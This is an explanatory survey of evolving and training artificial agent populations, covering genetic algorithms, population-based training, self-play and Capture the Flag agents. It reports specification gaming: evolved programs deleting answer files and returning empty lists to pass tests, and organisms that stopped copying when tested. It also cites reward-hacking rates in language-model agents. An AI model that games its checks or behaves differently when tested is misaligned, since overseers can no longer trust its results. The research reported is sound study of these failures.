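# Evolving and training populations of artificial agents: what simulated evolution and multi-agent experiments have shown

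## What does it mean to evolve or train a population of artificial agents?

An artificial agent is a program that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses what to do next. It may be the controller of a simulated robot, or a neural network (a program whose behaviour depends on many adjustable numbers, called weights) that plays a game. Researchers who evolve or train a population of agents keep many different agents at once and compare them, copy them or make them interact. Engineers do this to find designs and strategies. Biologists do it to watch evolution under conditions they control, as do researchers in artificial life, the field that studies lifelike processes in computers. According to *Digital Genesis* (Taylor, Dorin and Korb, 2015), the idea is as old as the digital computer.

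### Why evolution can run in a computer

Taylor and colleagues state Darwin's argument for natural selection so that it applies to any system whose members vary, reproduce at different rates and pass on their characteristics, whether or not they are made of flesh or have DNA. *The Surprising Creativity of Digital Evolution* (Lehman, Clune and colleagues, 2018) collects first-hand accounts from researchers in the field. It adopts a similar principle from the philosopher Daniel Dennett, that evolution occurs wherever there is replication, variation and competition.

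A population of programs can evolve without anyone choosing which ones survive. Suppose a computer has room for 100 programs. In each round, one of them leaves two copies of itself, the other 99 leave one each, and random deletions keep the total at 100. Chance aside, the ratio of fast copiers to slow ones doubles every round, from 1:99 at the start to 128:99 after seven rounds, when the fast copier's descendants are the majority. If copying is sometimes inexact, a few of the copies will copy faster still and spread in the same way. With perfect copying, the process would stop once the fastest copier already present had taken over.

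The vocabulary comes from biology. A genome is the stored description from which the computer builds an individual, such as a string of bits, a piece of code, or a list of network weights. Replication means copying that description in memory. A mutation is a change, usually small and random, made during copying. Recombination, or crossover, builds a new genome from parts of two parents' genomes. A fitness function gives each individual a numerical score, which the computer uses to choose which individuals to copy. For a walking robot, the score might be the distance covered before a fall.

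### A genetic algorithm worked by hand

The genetic algorithm, which John Holland introduced in the 1970s, combines these parts in a loop: score the population, choose parents, recombine and mutate their genomes, and repeat with the children. *The Basics*, a chapter of a 2025 textbook on evolving neural networks, describes the usual options at each step. The following example uses the simplest ones.

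Take strings of six bits and let fitness be the number of ones, so that 111111 is the best possible string. The rules are these:

- The two fittest strings become the parents (truncation selection).
- The parents cross twice. Each time they swap everything after a random cut point (single-point crossover), which gives two children per crossing.
- Chance picks two of the four children and flips one random bit in each.
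- The four children replace the whole old population.

The starting population is 100000 (fitness 1), 110100 (3), 000011 (2) and 010000 (1), with a mean fitness of 1.75. The parents are therefore 110100 and 000011.

| Generation 1: cut | Child after crossover | Mutation | Result | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after bit 3 | 110011 | none | 110011 | 4 |
| after bit 3 | 000100 | none | 000100 | 1 |
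| after bit 1 | 100011 | bit 5 becomes 0 | 100001 | 2 |
| after bit 1 | 010100 | bit 3 becomes 1 | 011100 | 3 |

The mean is now 2.5, and the new parents are 110011 and 011100.

| Generation 2: cut | Child after crossover | Mutation | Result | Fitness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| after bit 4 | 110000 | bit 5 becomes 1 | 110010 | 3 |
| after bit 4 | 011111 | none | 011111 | 5 |
| after bit 2 | 111100 | bit 2 becomes 0 | 101100 | 3 |
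| after bit 2 | 010011 | none | 010011 | 3 |

The mean has reached 3.5 and the best string has five ones. If the next round happens to cut 110010 and 011111 after the first bit, joining the start of the first string to the end of the second would produce 111111.

No string in the starting population had a 1 in the third place, so crossover alone could never have reached the goal without a mutation to supply it. The mutations did not raise the average, because in each generation one mutation added a 1 and the other removed a 1. Crossover only moved 1s between strings, so the entire rise in the average came from the choice of parents.

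A genetic algorithm is useful when there are too many possibilities for a computer to check them all, which is not the case with 64 strings. In *Embodied Intelligence via Learning and Evolution*, Gupta, Savarese and colleagues (2021) evolved the bodies of simulated animals in a space of about 10^18 possible designs, and tested 4,000 of them in a typical run.

The choice of selection rule also matters. Truncation selection improves a population quickly, but *The Basics* warns that it can reduce diversity. The whole population may then gather around a local optimum, a solution that is better than similar ones but not necessarily the best overall. Tournament selection is gentler. The computer draws a small random group and copies its fittest member, so a middling individual can still be copied if the rest of its group is weak.

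### Selection by a score and selection by survival

Lehman and colleagues compare writing a fitness function to breeding horses, where people decide which animals mate and selection reflects human goals.

Evolution can also run without a score. Programs copy themselves and compete for limited computer resources, such as memory to hold the copies or processor time to run the copying. *Self-Replicating Neural Programs* (2021) describes a very simple version in which memory holds a fixed number of programs, 16 in one experiment. Once memory is full, any program that copies itself overwrites another, and the fastest copiers eventually replace the rest. *Evolutionary Self-Replication as a Mechanism for Producing Artificial Intelligence* (2021) says that evolutionary algorithms use artificial selection, whereas self-replicating programs undergo natural selection. Tierra and Avida are the classic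 worlds of self-copying programs, but Avida does not fit this distinction perfectly. As *Origin of life in a digital microcosm* (2017) explains, an Avida program that can perform certain logic operations runs more instructions per unit of time and so copies itself sooner.

*Coevolution of self-replication and function in a digital primordial soup* (Cicala, Niklasson and colleagues, 2026) shows how much the two kinds of selection can differ. The experiment filled 32 grids with 524,288 random programs of 32 bytes each and had no built-in reproduction. In each round, every program had a 1 in 64 chance of a random change to one byte. The system then tested whether each program could compute a given polynomial correctly for three inputs. It paired each selected program with a partner, usually a neighbour, joined the two end to end, ran the combined code, and wrote the two halves back to their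 original places. Passing the test raised a program's chance of being selected for pairing from 0.3 to 1 but did not copy it, so to spread, a program had to overwrite its partner with its own bytes.

Programs that copied themselves arose from the random bytes. The first to take over needed all 32 bytes for copying, which left no room for arithmetic, so the number of solved tasks fell as they spread. It recovered only when a copier that took up just a few bytes displaced them. A breeder selecting for arithmetic would have discarded the early copiers, but they spread here because solving tasks didn't help a program that could not reproduce.

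### Evolution across generations and learning within a lifetime

Evolution changes which individuals are in a population, while learning changes an individual during its lifetime. The standard way to train a neural network is gradient descent, in which the computer calculates whether a small increase in each weight would raise or lower the error, then shifts all the weights slightly in the direction that lowers it. In reinforcement learning, the agent acts, receives a numerical reward, and adjusts its behaviour to get more of it, often by gradient descent as well.

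In practice, the two methods differ in how much information they need. Gradient descent needs an error that the computer can trace back to each weight, while a genetic algorithm needs only one number per individual. Ignoring a good gradient is usually wasteful, but some choices, such as how many limbs a robot should have, have no gradient. And when a reward arrives long after the action that earned it, the estimated gradient may be so noisy that, according to *The Basics*, one might as well do without it.

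Evolution strategies are a related family of methods that keep a central set of numbers, such as a network's weights, and score many randomly perturbed copies of it in each round. They then shift the centre towards the perturbations that scored well. In the version that Qiu, Gan and colleagues (2025), in *Evolution Strategies at Scale*, used, the update is

θ(new) = θ(old) + α · (1/N) · Σ Rₙεₙ

where θ stands for the weights, N for the number of copies, εₙ for the random perturbation of copy n, Rₙ for its score relative to the other copies, and α for the size of the step. Qiu and colleagues applied this to language models, networks that produce text, with up to eight billion weights. They needed only 30 copies per round, where earlier work on far smaller networks had used 10,000 or more. On a puzzle that asks for an arithmetic expression equal to a target number, one three-billion-weight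 model went from 10.0% to 60.5% correct, against 32.5% for the best reinforcement learning run. For a smaller model the margin was slight, 16.8% against 14.5%. These are the team's own measurements on a single kind of puzzle, so they show that the method works at this size, and rather less about which method is better in general.

Researchers also combine evolution and learning, usually by running a learning loop inside an evolutionary one. In an experiment by Gupta and colleagues, evolution shaped the bodies of simulated animals, and reinforcement learning trained the networks that controlled them. The population held 576 animals with different bodies. Each had five million interactions with its environment in which to learn to move, and its average final reward became its fitness. The computer then repeatedly drew groups of four, copied the body plan of the fittest in each group with a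 mutation, and trained the child. Each new animal replaced the oldest, which kept the population at 576.

In this scheme, a child inherits its parent's body plan but nothing that the parent learned. Biologists call this Darwinian inheritance. In Lamarckian inheritance, a child receives what its parent learned. Biologists now reject this as an account of heredity in nature, but programmers can still use it. Population-based training, which replaces poor agents with altered copies of good ones partway through training, is Lamarckian.

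*How Learning Can Guide Evolution* (Hinton and Nowlan, 1987) showed in a simulation that organisms that learned evolved much faster than organisms that did not, even though nothing they learned entered the genome. Without learning, a genome close to a good solution would score no better than one far from it. If its carrier can learn the rest, the genome scores higher, so selection can favour genomes that are closer to the solution. When learning also has disadvantages, selection favours genomes that require less of it, and behaviour that ancestors learned slowly can become quick to learn or even innate in their descendants. This is called the Baldwin effect, after the psychologist who proposed it in 1896.

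Gupta and colleagues report a Baldwin effect in the evolution of bodies. They measured how much training the best 100 animals needed to reach a fixed level of fitness, and found that it fell by about half within ten generations. Later bodies were more stable and used less energy, which probably made them easier to control. However, *Neuroevolution Arena* (2026), in which evolution sets one layer of a network and reinforcement learning trains another, cautions that dividing the work between evolution and learning in advance does not demonstrate a Baldwin effect.

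### What "emergent" and "surprising" mean

Behaviour is emergent if it arises from a system's rules and interactions without anyone programming it or directly rewarding it. For example, the simulated animals that evolved in the hardest environment, where they had to push a box across rough ground, spent less energy on their work than those that evolved on flat ground, even though their fitness score did not directly reward saving energy.

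Whether an outcome is surprising depends on the observer. Lehman and colleagues call an outcome surprising if it differs significantly from what the experimenter expected, whether from intuition, experience or theory. An emergent behaviour therefore need not be surprising. For example, self-copying programs emerged in the soup of Cicala and colleagues, but the team had good reason to expect them because Agüera y Arcas and colleagues had reported the same result in 2024.

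A program can surprise the person who wrote it, even though it consists of unambiguous instructions in a fixed order. To explain this, Lehman and colleagues cite a result that goes back to Alan Turing in 1936, which is that for many programs nobody can predict the outcome without running them. The result rules out a general method for predicting what every program will do, but it does not show that any particular evolutionary run is unpredictable. In the six-bit example, anyone can see where the search is heading. Most real experiments are probably hard to predict simply because a run contains many chance events, each of which alters what the later ones can do.

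Hindsight bias also complicates the matter. People who know an outcome tend to overestimate how predictable it was, so a reader who sees a strange solution together with its explanation may wonder how the researchers missed it. Lehman and colleagues therefore ask readers to give the experimenters some leeway. That seems fair, but the evidence of surprise is still the researchers' own accounts, and Lehman and colleagues chose their 32 anecdotes from 90 that researchers sent in because they had something odd to tell. The anecdotes show that such surprises occur in many different systems, but not how often. Predictions written down before each run would be better evidence.

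The kind of experiment determines how much there is to predict. Some researchers optimise a population for a score they wrote themselves. Others train agents against one another, so each agent's task changes as its opponents improve. Others let groups develop separately and then bring them together, to see whether habits that work within a group also work with strangers. Still others run worlds without any goal, to see whether new things keep appearing.

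## Why do genetic algorithms find solutions that people would not?

A genetic algorithm selects individuals by a score, which is usually a rough measure of what the researchers want. It copies any individual that scores well, including ones the researchers would have rejected at a glance. Many of the field's strange results arise this way. Others turned out to be good solutions that nobody had thought of.

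Lehman and colleagues sort their 32 anecdotes into four rough classes: scores that did not measure what the researchers intended, bugs that the population exploited, valid solutions that nobody expected, and solutions that resemble those of living things.

### Scores that miss the goal

In 1994 Karl Sims evolved simulated creatures built from connected blocks, along with the small neural networks that moved their joints. He wanted creatures that could travel over land using limbs or snake-like wriggling, so he scored each one by its average speed over the ground during a life of ten simulated seconds. Instead, the creatures evolved to be tall and rigid and fell over. A tall body starts with a lot of potential energy, which the fall turns into speed. Some also somersaulted, which carried them further. Sims closed the loophole by letting each creature fall and settle before scoring began.

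Peter Krcah later bred creatures for jumping. He originally scored each creature by the greatest height its centre of gravity reached, but some runs produced static towers that scored well without moving. He first tried to fix this by scoring the distance between the ground and the block that had started out lowest. A motionless tower then scored nothing, because its lowest block stayed on the ground. Some of the new winners were long thin poles with a few large blocks at the top. Instead of jumping, they kicked off, fell head first and swung the foot of the pole into the air, which raised the score nearly tenfold.

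GenProg, a system that repairs faulty programs by evolving changes to their code, measures a program's fitness by the number of tests it passes. In one trial, the faulty program was supposed to sort numbers, and the tests checked whether the numbers in the output were in order. GenProg produced a version that always returned an empty list, which passed because it contained nothing out of order. In another experiment, the scoring code compared each program's output with correct answers stored in text files. One candidate deleted the files, and the scoring code then gave full marks to every candidate.

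GenProg's repairs have also been rechecked, which is rare for results of this kind. Its developers had reported repairs for 55 of 105 defects in real software. *An Analysis of Patch Plausibility and Correctness for Generate-and-Validate Patch Generation Systems* (Qi, Long and colleagues, 2015) examined the repairs and found correct ones for only two defects. For 37 of the 55, none of the repairs gave the right output even on the test inputs, because some tests checked only that the program had finished without signalling an error. Of the 110 repairs that gave the right output on the tests, 104 amounted to deleting one piece of the program or making it stop early. Qi and colleagues then wrote a tool that can only remove functionality, and it found correct repairs for three defects, one more than GenProg.

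When the researchers strengthened the tests and reran GenProg on the cases it had got wrong, it produced no repairs. They suggest two reasons. The changes GenProg can make may include hardly any correct repairs. Also, most of the faulty programs already passed every test but one, so a half-finished repair scored no better than no repair, and the search had little to guide it. Nearly everything GenProg produced in this case was an exploit.

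### Bugs in the game or the simulator

In the Atari game Q\*bert, the player scores points by jumping between platforms. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, used an evolution strategy to train networks with about 1.7 million weights to play it. In each round, they scored 798 randomly altered copies of a network and used the best 50 to update it. One resulting network completed the first level and then jumped between platforms, apparently at random. For reasons the team could not explain, the game did not advance to the next level. Instead, the platforms blinked and the score rose until time ran out, reaching close to a million points. The previous record was about 24,000. According to Lehman and colleagues, even the game's original developers, who had worked on a different version, did not know of the bug.

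The million-point score is a best case. Two of the three training runs in the main comparison averaged about 16,700 and 5,100 points, so they cannot have found the bug. The network from the third run found it but still scored low in 22 of its 30 evaluation games, so its average was about 263,000.

Another Q\*bert network repeatedly lured an enemy into jumping off the edge after it. Lehman and colleagues call this a bug because, they say, the game did not count the lost life. Chrabaszcz and colleagues write that the player does lose a life, but that killing the enemy earns enough points for a new one. If so, the trick is within the rules. The accounts differ even though Chrabaszcz and Hutter co-wrote both papers, so even a fact-checked anecdote may not describe the mechanism exactly.

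Physics simulators have similar weak spots. Nick Cheney and colleagues evolved soft robots made of small cells. To save time, their simulator used larger time steps for bodies with fewer cells. The population evolved towards bodies of only a few cells, with steps so large that the bottom cells sank into the ground before the simulator detected a collision. The simulator then pushed them back up. These repeated pushes added energy that had no physical source, which made the robots vibrate and drift quickly across the ground. To prevent this, the researchers raised the minimum body size, increased the damping on contact with the ground and changed how the simulator calculated its time steps.

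### Valid solutions that nobody expected

Some of the same soft robots evolved bodies that resemble those of animals. Cheney's system offered four materials: two kinds of muscle that contracted in opposition, a soft support and a stiff one. In one evolved body, each kind of muscle occupied its own region, and the two worked against each other much as the biceps and triceps do, which made the robot crawl like an inchworm. Another body used the stiff material like bone, which allowed long, thin limbs and a gait similar to a horse's gallop. The researchers had supplied the muscle and the stiff material, so the convergence with animals is in how evolution arranged them.

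Laura Grabowski and colleagues evolved digital organisms to follow a trail of nutrients. An organism could sense whether there was food beneath it and which way the trail turned, but not where the trail ended. It gained points for covering more of the trail and lost points for stepping off it. The researchers therefore expected the best organism to take one step too many and lose a few points. In one run, an organism got a perfect score because its code counted steps and stopped after a fixed number, at the end of the trail.

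Lehman and colleagues classify an experiment by Kai Ellefsen and colleagues as a case of a misspecified score. Ellefsen's team wanted networks that learned during their lifetime which objects were food and which were poison. The best networks had almost no connections and ignored most of their sensor input. Food and poison always alternated, so a network could get every choice right by refusing whatever came after food and eating whatever came after poison. Randomising the order solved the problem.

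Both populations used a regularity that the researchers had left in the environment. The alternating eaters failed once the order was random, and the step counter would presumably fail on a trail of a different length. One result counts as elegant and the other as a cheat partly because of what the researchers were trying to study.

### The organisms that stopped copying when tested

Charles Ofria experimented with self-copying programs at high mutation rates. As in Avida, a program could copy itself sooner by performing certain tasks. Ofria wanted to separate the benefit of faster copying from that of robustness against harmful mutations, so he tried to remove every mutation that made copying faster. Whenever a mutation occurred, the system paused, measured how fast the mutant copied itself in an isolated test environment, and deleted it if it was faster than its parent.

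Copying rates should then have stopped improving, and at first they did, but later they began to rise again. Ofria eventually noticed that the test environment always supplied the same inputs. The organisms had evolved to recognise those inputs and stop copying during the test, so the system let them through. In the normal environment, they copied faster than their ancestors.

A program can evolve this behavior without understanding that it is in a test. The system deleted fast copiers only if they copied quickly during the test, so a mutant whose code happened to respond differently to the test inputs survived, and its descendants outgrew the rest. Ofria intended only to remove fast copiers, but the test also selected for programs that responded differently to the two environments.

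He next gave the test environment the same random mix of inputs as the normal one. This helped, but the rates still rose slowly, because organisms now used the randomness to perform the tasks only some of the time. A mutant that performs a task half the time has a 50% chance of not performing it during the test and so surviving. The system tested only new mutants, so offspring that were exact copies were not tested, and about half of them would perform the task and copy faster.

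Ofria's successful repair was to track copying rates along each line of descent and remove, as the experiment ran, any organism that would otherwise have copied itself faster than its ancestors. A program could no longer escape removal by behaving differently in one short, separate test.

### Why the search ends up in odd places

Genetic algorithms can return solutions that no expert would consider, because designers don't think to write down requirements that rule them out. One evolved lens system performed twice as well as the two designs that an earlier, non-evolutionary search had identified as probably optimal. It met every formal requirement, but one of its lenses was more than 20 metres thick. William Punch worked with physicists who wanted new low-energy arrangements of carbon atoms, using their own energy model to score candidates. The search placed all the atoms at the same point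 in space. The physicists corrected the model, but the next result broke a different physical law, and they ended the collaboration.

The loophole is also often simpler than the intended solution. Walking requires limbs, joints and timing that fit together, while falling over requires only height. Selection is based on current performance, so in an early generation a creature that falls well will beat one that has only partly evolved the ability to walk. The falling creature's descendants then take over the population, and the partly evolved walk is lost.

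Some strange solutions are also easy to find by chance, because they take up a large share of the possible genomes. Watson, Ficici and Pollack (2002), in *Embodied Evolution*, evolved eight small physical robots to drive towards a lamp. Each controller's only input was one bit showing whether the left light sensor received more light than the right. Four whole numbers from −8 to 7 converted that bit into the speeds of two wheels, which allows 16⁴, or 65,536, different controllers. A robot that reached the lamp gained virtual energy. The more energy it had, the more often it broadcast a mutated copy of one of its four numbers by infrared, and the less likely it was to accept a number from another robot, so the robots evolved without a central computer choosing the parents.

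With one bit of input, a controller can only switch between two motions. In Valentino Braitenberg's textbook design, a robot turns slightly left when the light is on its left and slightly right when it is on its right. The controller's numbers must balance so that a small turn one way becomes a small turn the other way when the input changes. Many of the evolved robots instead kept turning in the same direction, but the light tightened or loosened the curve, so their loops carried them towards the lamp. Far more combinations of numbers produce this behaviour, so a random search is much more likely to find it.

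Spinning was also more robust. It still worked at high motor speeds, where the textbook robot could not correct its course quickly enough. It was less affected by small differences between individual robots, and spinning robots got stuck in corners less often. Watson and colleagues report that their evolved controllers outperformed a hand-designed one.

Selection can also favour genomes that copying is unlikely to damage, even though the score does not measure this. Researchers who evolved computer programs found that the programs kept growing and filled up with code that did nothing. Suppose one program has ten working lines, and another has the same ten plus 90 useless ones. A random change to one line always hits working code in the first program, but only one time in ten in the second. Most changes to working code do harm, so the padded program leaves more intact offspring although it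 scores no better. Over many generations this slows the search, because fewer mutations have any effect.

### An evolved antenna in space

The method can do well when the score and the simulator are good. NASA's Space Technology 5 mission consisted of three satellites, each about half a metre across, with one antenna on the top and one on the bottom. Linden, Hornby and colleagues evolved an antenna for them. The genome was a set of building instructions: add a piece of wire of a certain length, or turn by a certain angle around one of three axes. A simulator calculated how each design would perform, and the fitness function multiplied three penalties, so lower was better:

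F = VSWR × gain error × gain outlier

VSWR, the voltage standing wave ratio, rises when the antenna reflects more of the signal back down its feed line. Gain is the strength of the signal in a given direction. The gain error measures how far the gain falls short of the target, and the outlier term counts the directions in which the gain is below the permitted minimum.

According to a NASA summary, *Computer-Automated Evolution of Spacecraft X-Band Antennas*, the team used two evolutionary algorithms with different genomes and fitness functions, and built the best antenna from each. During testing, the mission's orbit changed, so the antennas also had to work straight upwards, where the original four-armed shape had a blind spot. The engineers switched to a single arm without branches and replaced the outlier term with one that rewarded even coverage. They had a new antenna in less than a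 month. It flew in March 2006 and was, according to Linden and colleagues, the first computer-evolved hardware in space.

A contractor had already designed a conventional antenna for the mission. On a mock-up of the satellite, two conventional antennas achieved 38% efficiency, one conventional and one evolved antenna achieved 80%, and two evolved antennas achieved 93%. The evolved design took about three person-months of work, compared with about five for the conventional one. Comparing against a single human design doesn't show that evolution beats antenna engineers in general. But the team built the evolved antenna and confirmed in a test chamber that it met the requirements, so it didn't work only in the simulator.

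### Are these really non-human solutions?

Many of these anecdotes don't show that evolution finds solutions outside human thinking, because people also exploit scores. Lehman and colleagues make this point with reference to Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure tends to become corrupted once people are under pressure to meet it. A programmer paid only for passing the tests might well return an empty list too, though programmers normally don't because they know what sorting is for.

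The researchers' choices also shape the results. One of Krcah's swimming creatures had a tiny, useless fin on its back. The fin had begun as a large block, which later got in the way. Krcah's mutations could never remove a body part completely, so the block shrank to the smallest permitted size and moved to where it did the least harm. With a different mutation rule, it would probably have disappeared. Braitenberg's design might have been easier to find if Watson's robots had measured the brightness of the light instead of receiving one bit. The engineers chose to make the antenna a single wire, partly because branching antennas had been hard to build precisely enough. Adrian Thompson's evolved circuit, which relied on physical peculiarities of one chip, probably comes closest to a design that no person would have made.

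The spinning robots and the antenna are better evidence than the bugs because researchers compared both evolved solutions with human ones, and the evolved solutions did better. These cases suggest that evolution can find good designs that people overlook, within a range of designs that people have defined.

### How often do exploits occur?

Lehman and colleagues conclude that surprise is common in digital evolution, although stories chosen for their oddity can't be used to estimate a rate. The published record also omits many exploits, because researchers usually fix the bug, rerun the experiment and publish only the final version. Lehman and colleagues suggest surveying practitioners about how often they are surprised.

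The recent counts come from reinforcement learning and language models, where researchers call the same thing reward hacking or specification gaming. In *Detecting Proxy Gaming in RL and LLM Alignment via Evaluator Stress Tests* (2025), experts labelled 2,156 reinforcement learning episodes and found hacking in 21.3%. The rate was 28.7% in Atari games and 16.2% in MuJoCo, a physics simulator. It ranged from 17.8% to 26.4% across learning algorithms, so the overall figure depends on the choice of environments and algorithms. Most cases were of low or medium severity.

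Language-model agents that can use tools have shown lower rates. *Reward Hacking Benchmark* (2026) reports exploit rates from 0% for two Claude models from 2025 to 13.9% for DeepSeek-R1-Zero. *EvalSafetyGap* (2026), a survey of such evaluations, compares DeepSeek-R1-Zero with DeepSeek-V3, a sibling model without the same reinforcement learning, which had a rate of 0.6%. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that training models to reason by reinforcement learning raised the rate in all four pairs of open models it compared, by between 32% and 170%. These results fit the evolutionary cases, in which harder optimisation for a flawed score also led to more use of the flaw, but they do not show how often a genetic algorithm would exploit such a flaw.

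Researchers also have to decide what to count as an exploit. *Hack-Verifiable Environments* (2026) uses games in which a program can detect specified hacks. That makes the count exact, but it omits loopholes the designers did not know about, such as the Q\*bert bug. *OWE-Bench* (2026), a test of engineering work, counts an exploit attempt only if the agent's commands show its purpose, and people checked each finding by hand. The requirement to show purpose would be hard to apply to an evolved population, since random mutations have none.

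*EvalSafetyGap* argues against combining different kinds of exploit into one rate. It says researchers should report what they counted, how many independent runs they made, how they decided what was an exploit, and whether the behaviour continued after they closed the loophole. Among the evolutionary cases, the analysis of GenProg by Qi and colleagues comes closest to this standard. They counted defects, wrote or identified a test that exposed each wrong repair, and reran the search with those tests in place.

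## How does population-based training work, and what has it produced?

Population-based training trains many neural networks at once and periodically replaces poor ones with altered copies of good ones. Gradient descent still adjusts the weights, while evolution adjusts the hyperparameters, which are settings that engineers normally fix before training starts. The best known is the learning rate, which controls how far each update moves the weights. Training becomes unstable if the rate is too high and takes far too long if it is too low.

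Engineers usually chose these settings in one of two ways. They could finish one training run, look at the result and try again, which gives good settings but can take weeks. Or they could start many runs with different settings and keep the best one, which is faster but wastes most of the computation on bad runs. Jaderberg, Dalibard and colleagues (2017), in *Population Based Training of Neural Networks*, combined the two by letting parallel runs copy from each other before they finish.

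### The algorithm

One common version looks like this:

```
start N agents with random weights and random settings
for every agent, in parallel, until training ends:
    train for a while with the current settings
    score the agent and publish the score
    if it has trained long enough since its last change
       and it is in the bottom 20% of the population:
        pick an agent at random from the top 20%
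        copy that agent's weights and settings
        multiply each copied setting by 0.8 or 1.2
return the agent with the highest score
```

Each agent reads the others' scores and weights from shared storage and applies the rule to itself, so no central program has to run the population. The score can be a quantity that gradient descent cannot optimise directly, such as a standard measure of translation quality.

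The following example uses four agents and invented numbers. Only the learning rate varies. At each check, the worst agent copies the best one, then randomly halves or doubles the learning rate. Each cell gives the agent's score, followed in brackets by the learning rate it has just used.

| Check | A | B | C | D | After the check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 30 (0.008) | 24 (0.004) | 17 (0.002) | 9 (0.001) | D copies A, rate becomes 0.004 |
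| 2 | 38 (0.008) | 37 (0.004) | 29 (0.002) | 45 (0.004) | C copies D, rate becomes 0.002 |
| 3 | 39 (0.008) | 46 (0.004) | 58 (0.002) | 52 (0.004) | A copies C, rate becomes 0.004 |
| 4 | 57 (0.004) | 50 (0.004) | 66 (0.002) | 55 (0.004) | B copies C, rate becomes 0.001 |

The best network at check 4 is C, with a score of 66. Its weights were trained in A at a rate of 0.008 for the first period, in D at 0.004 for the second, and in C at 0.002 for the last two, a schedule nobody wrote in advance. A high rate was best at first, when the network was untrained, but A stalled when it kept that rate. C's original rate of 0.002 was too slow at the start but worked well later. Because a copy keeps what its parent learned, a new setting only has to suit the next stretch of training.

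When Jaderberg and colleagues used population-based training on translation networks, the learning rate started low, rose a thousandfold and then decayed, much like a schedule that experts had worked out by hand. Dropout, a setting that randomly switches off parts of the network during training, rose almost tenfold, fell back and then slowly rose again, a pattern experts would be unlikely to try. The team also did a new run with the settings fixed at the values a population had reached by the end of training. This run did worse than full population-based training, so the changes over time mattered.

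### How much it helps, and where it fails

A fair test of population-based training compares it with training the same number of agents separately with random settings. On 15 tasks in three-dimensional mazes and rooms, population-based training raised the best agent's average score from 93% to 106% of human performance. On four Atari games, it raised that score from 147% to 181%. The gain was small on six StarCraft II exercises (36% to 39%) and in translation, where the baseline settings had already been tuned extensively.

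A toy problem helps explain why copying weights matters so much. Two agents try to maximise 1.2 − (x² + y²), starting from x = y = 0.9. The first agent's training signal contains only x and the second's only y. Alone, each agent brings its own variable to zero and gets stuck at 1.2 − 0.81 = 0.39. If the weaker agent copies the stronger one's position every four steps, it can then reduce the variable the other could not, and most of the gap to 1.2 disappears. Random changes to the settings add only a little. In the maze tasks, though, agents had to copy both weights and settings to beat random search. Copying only the weights did about as well as random search, and copying only the settings did worse.

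Population-based training is greedy because it selects settings by their score at the next check. Lowering the learning rate often improves the score quickly but slows later learning. The algorithm may therefore overwrite an agent with a higher learning rate that might have scored best in the end.

Copying also reduces diversity. In the invented example, every agent descends from A once B has copied C. Jaderberg and colleagues drew family trees for their Atari and image-generation runs and found that all the final agents there also came from a single starting agent. Some other lines had survived for a long time, so the population explored several options first. But a line that dies out cannot return, and small populations lose lines quickly. With ten agents, population-based training scored below random search on two of the four Atari games, while with 80 it scored above random search on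 all four. The team found that 20 to 40 agents were enough for consistent gains.

The main drawback of population-based training is that it needs computing power for every member of the population, although it takes no longer than a single run. The method's greediness was still a research topic in 2025. *Iterated Population Based Training with Task-Agnostic Restarts* (2025) cites a paper from that February titled *To Be Greedy, or Not to Be*, and *Multiple-Frequencies Population-Based Training* (2025) proposes another variant of the method.

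### Why an agent that plays only itself can go in circles

In a competitive game, a population also supplies opponents. The simplest alternative is self-play, in which an agent trains against copies of itself. This keeps the opponent at the right level, but beating the latest version does not guarantee progress.

In rock-paper-scissors, an agent that always plays rock and trains against itself learns to play paper. The next version plays scissors, and the one after that plays rock again. Each version always beats the one before it, but after three rounds of training the agent has returned to its original strategy.

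Fictitious self-play trains each new version against an equal mixture of all the earlier ones. Suppose again that the first version plays rock, and that when two moves tie for the best average score, the agent picks the one it did not just play. The table shows the average score of each move against the mixture.

| Earlier versions (rock, paper, scissors) | Rock scores | Paper scores | Scissors scores | Next version |
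|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1, 0, 0 | 0 | 1 | −1 | paper |
| 1, 1, 0 | −1/2 | 1/2 | 0 | paper |
| 1, 2, 0 | −2/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 1 | −1/4 | 0 | 1/4 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 2 | 0 | −1/5 | 1/5 | scissors |
| 1, 2, 3 | 1/6 | −1/3 | 1/6 | rock |

After ten versions, the pool holds four that play rock, three that play paper and three that play scissors. The best reply is paper, which earns only 0.1 points per game. As the pool grows, it approaches a third of each, where no reply earns points on average. Game theorists call this a Nash equilibrium, a state in which no player can gain by changing only their own strategy.

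The individual versions in the table still cycle through the moves, but more slowly. The whole mixture becomes hard to beat, so a player who wants to be safe has to draw a version from it at random or learn to mix the moves itself. Simple self-play also visits the three moves equally often, but this matches the equilibrium only because the game is symmetric. If a win with rock were worth two points, the equilibrium would be a quarter rock, half paper and a quarter scissors. Fictitious self-play would approach those proportions, while simple self-play would still spend a third of its time on each move.

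Most games reward skill as well as the right choice of counter-strategy, and training against a balanced pool of opponents also encourages skill. A version that plays better gains points by beating many kinds of opponent, while one that only switches from rock to paper gains nothing because its wins and losses cancel out.

### Capture the Flag

Jaderberg, Czarnecki and colleagues applied both uses of a population to a version of the video game Quake III Arena in *Human-level performance in first-person multiplayer games with population-based deep reinforcement learning* (2018, published in *Science* in 2019). Two teams of two players each try to carry the other team's flag back to their own base. "Tagging" an opponent sends that player back to their own base. Each game lasts five minutes and takes place on a randomly generated map. Each agent saw only the image on its own screen, 84 by 84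 pixels, and could not communicate with its teammate outside the game.

An agent makes 4,500 decisions in a game and then finds out whether its team won. That single result says almost nothing about which decisions were good. The researchers therefore gave each agent its own internal rewards for 13 events, such as picking up a flag or being tagged, and let evolution set their size. Training had two loops:

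- Inner loop: change the agent's behaviour to maximise the expected value of Σ γᵗ w(ρₜ)
- Outer loop: change w and the training settings to maximise the probability that the agent's team wins

Here ρₜ is the game event at step t, w(ρₜ) is the internal reward for that event, and γ, set to 0.99, makes earlier rewards count slightly more. Reinforcement learning ran the inner loop, and population-based training ran the outer one. An agent could still learn to collect internal rewards without helping its team, just as the falling creatures scored well without walking. But it would then lose matches, and a copy of a better agent would probably replace it.

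The population had 30 agents. For each match, the system drew one agent at random and then chose the other three, favouring those of similar strength because agents learn little from a match whose winner is obvious beforehand. It measured strength with Elo ratings, which are also used in chess and convert the difference between two ratings into a probability of winning. From time to time, it compared an agent with a randomly chosen one, and if the agent's estimated chance of winning was low enough, the agent copied the stronger one's network, rewards and settings. Each copied number then had a 5% chance of changing by 20%. The agent had to play another 1,000 games before it could copy another agent.

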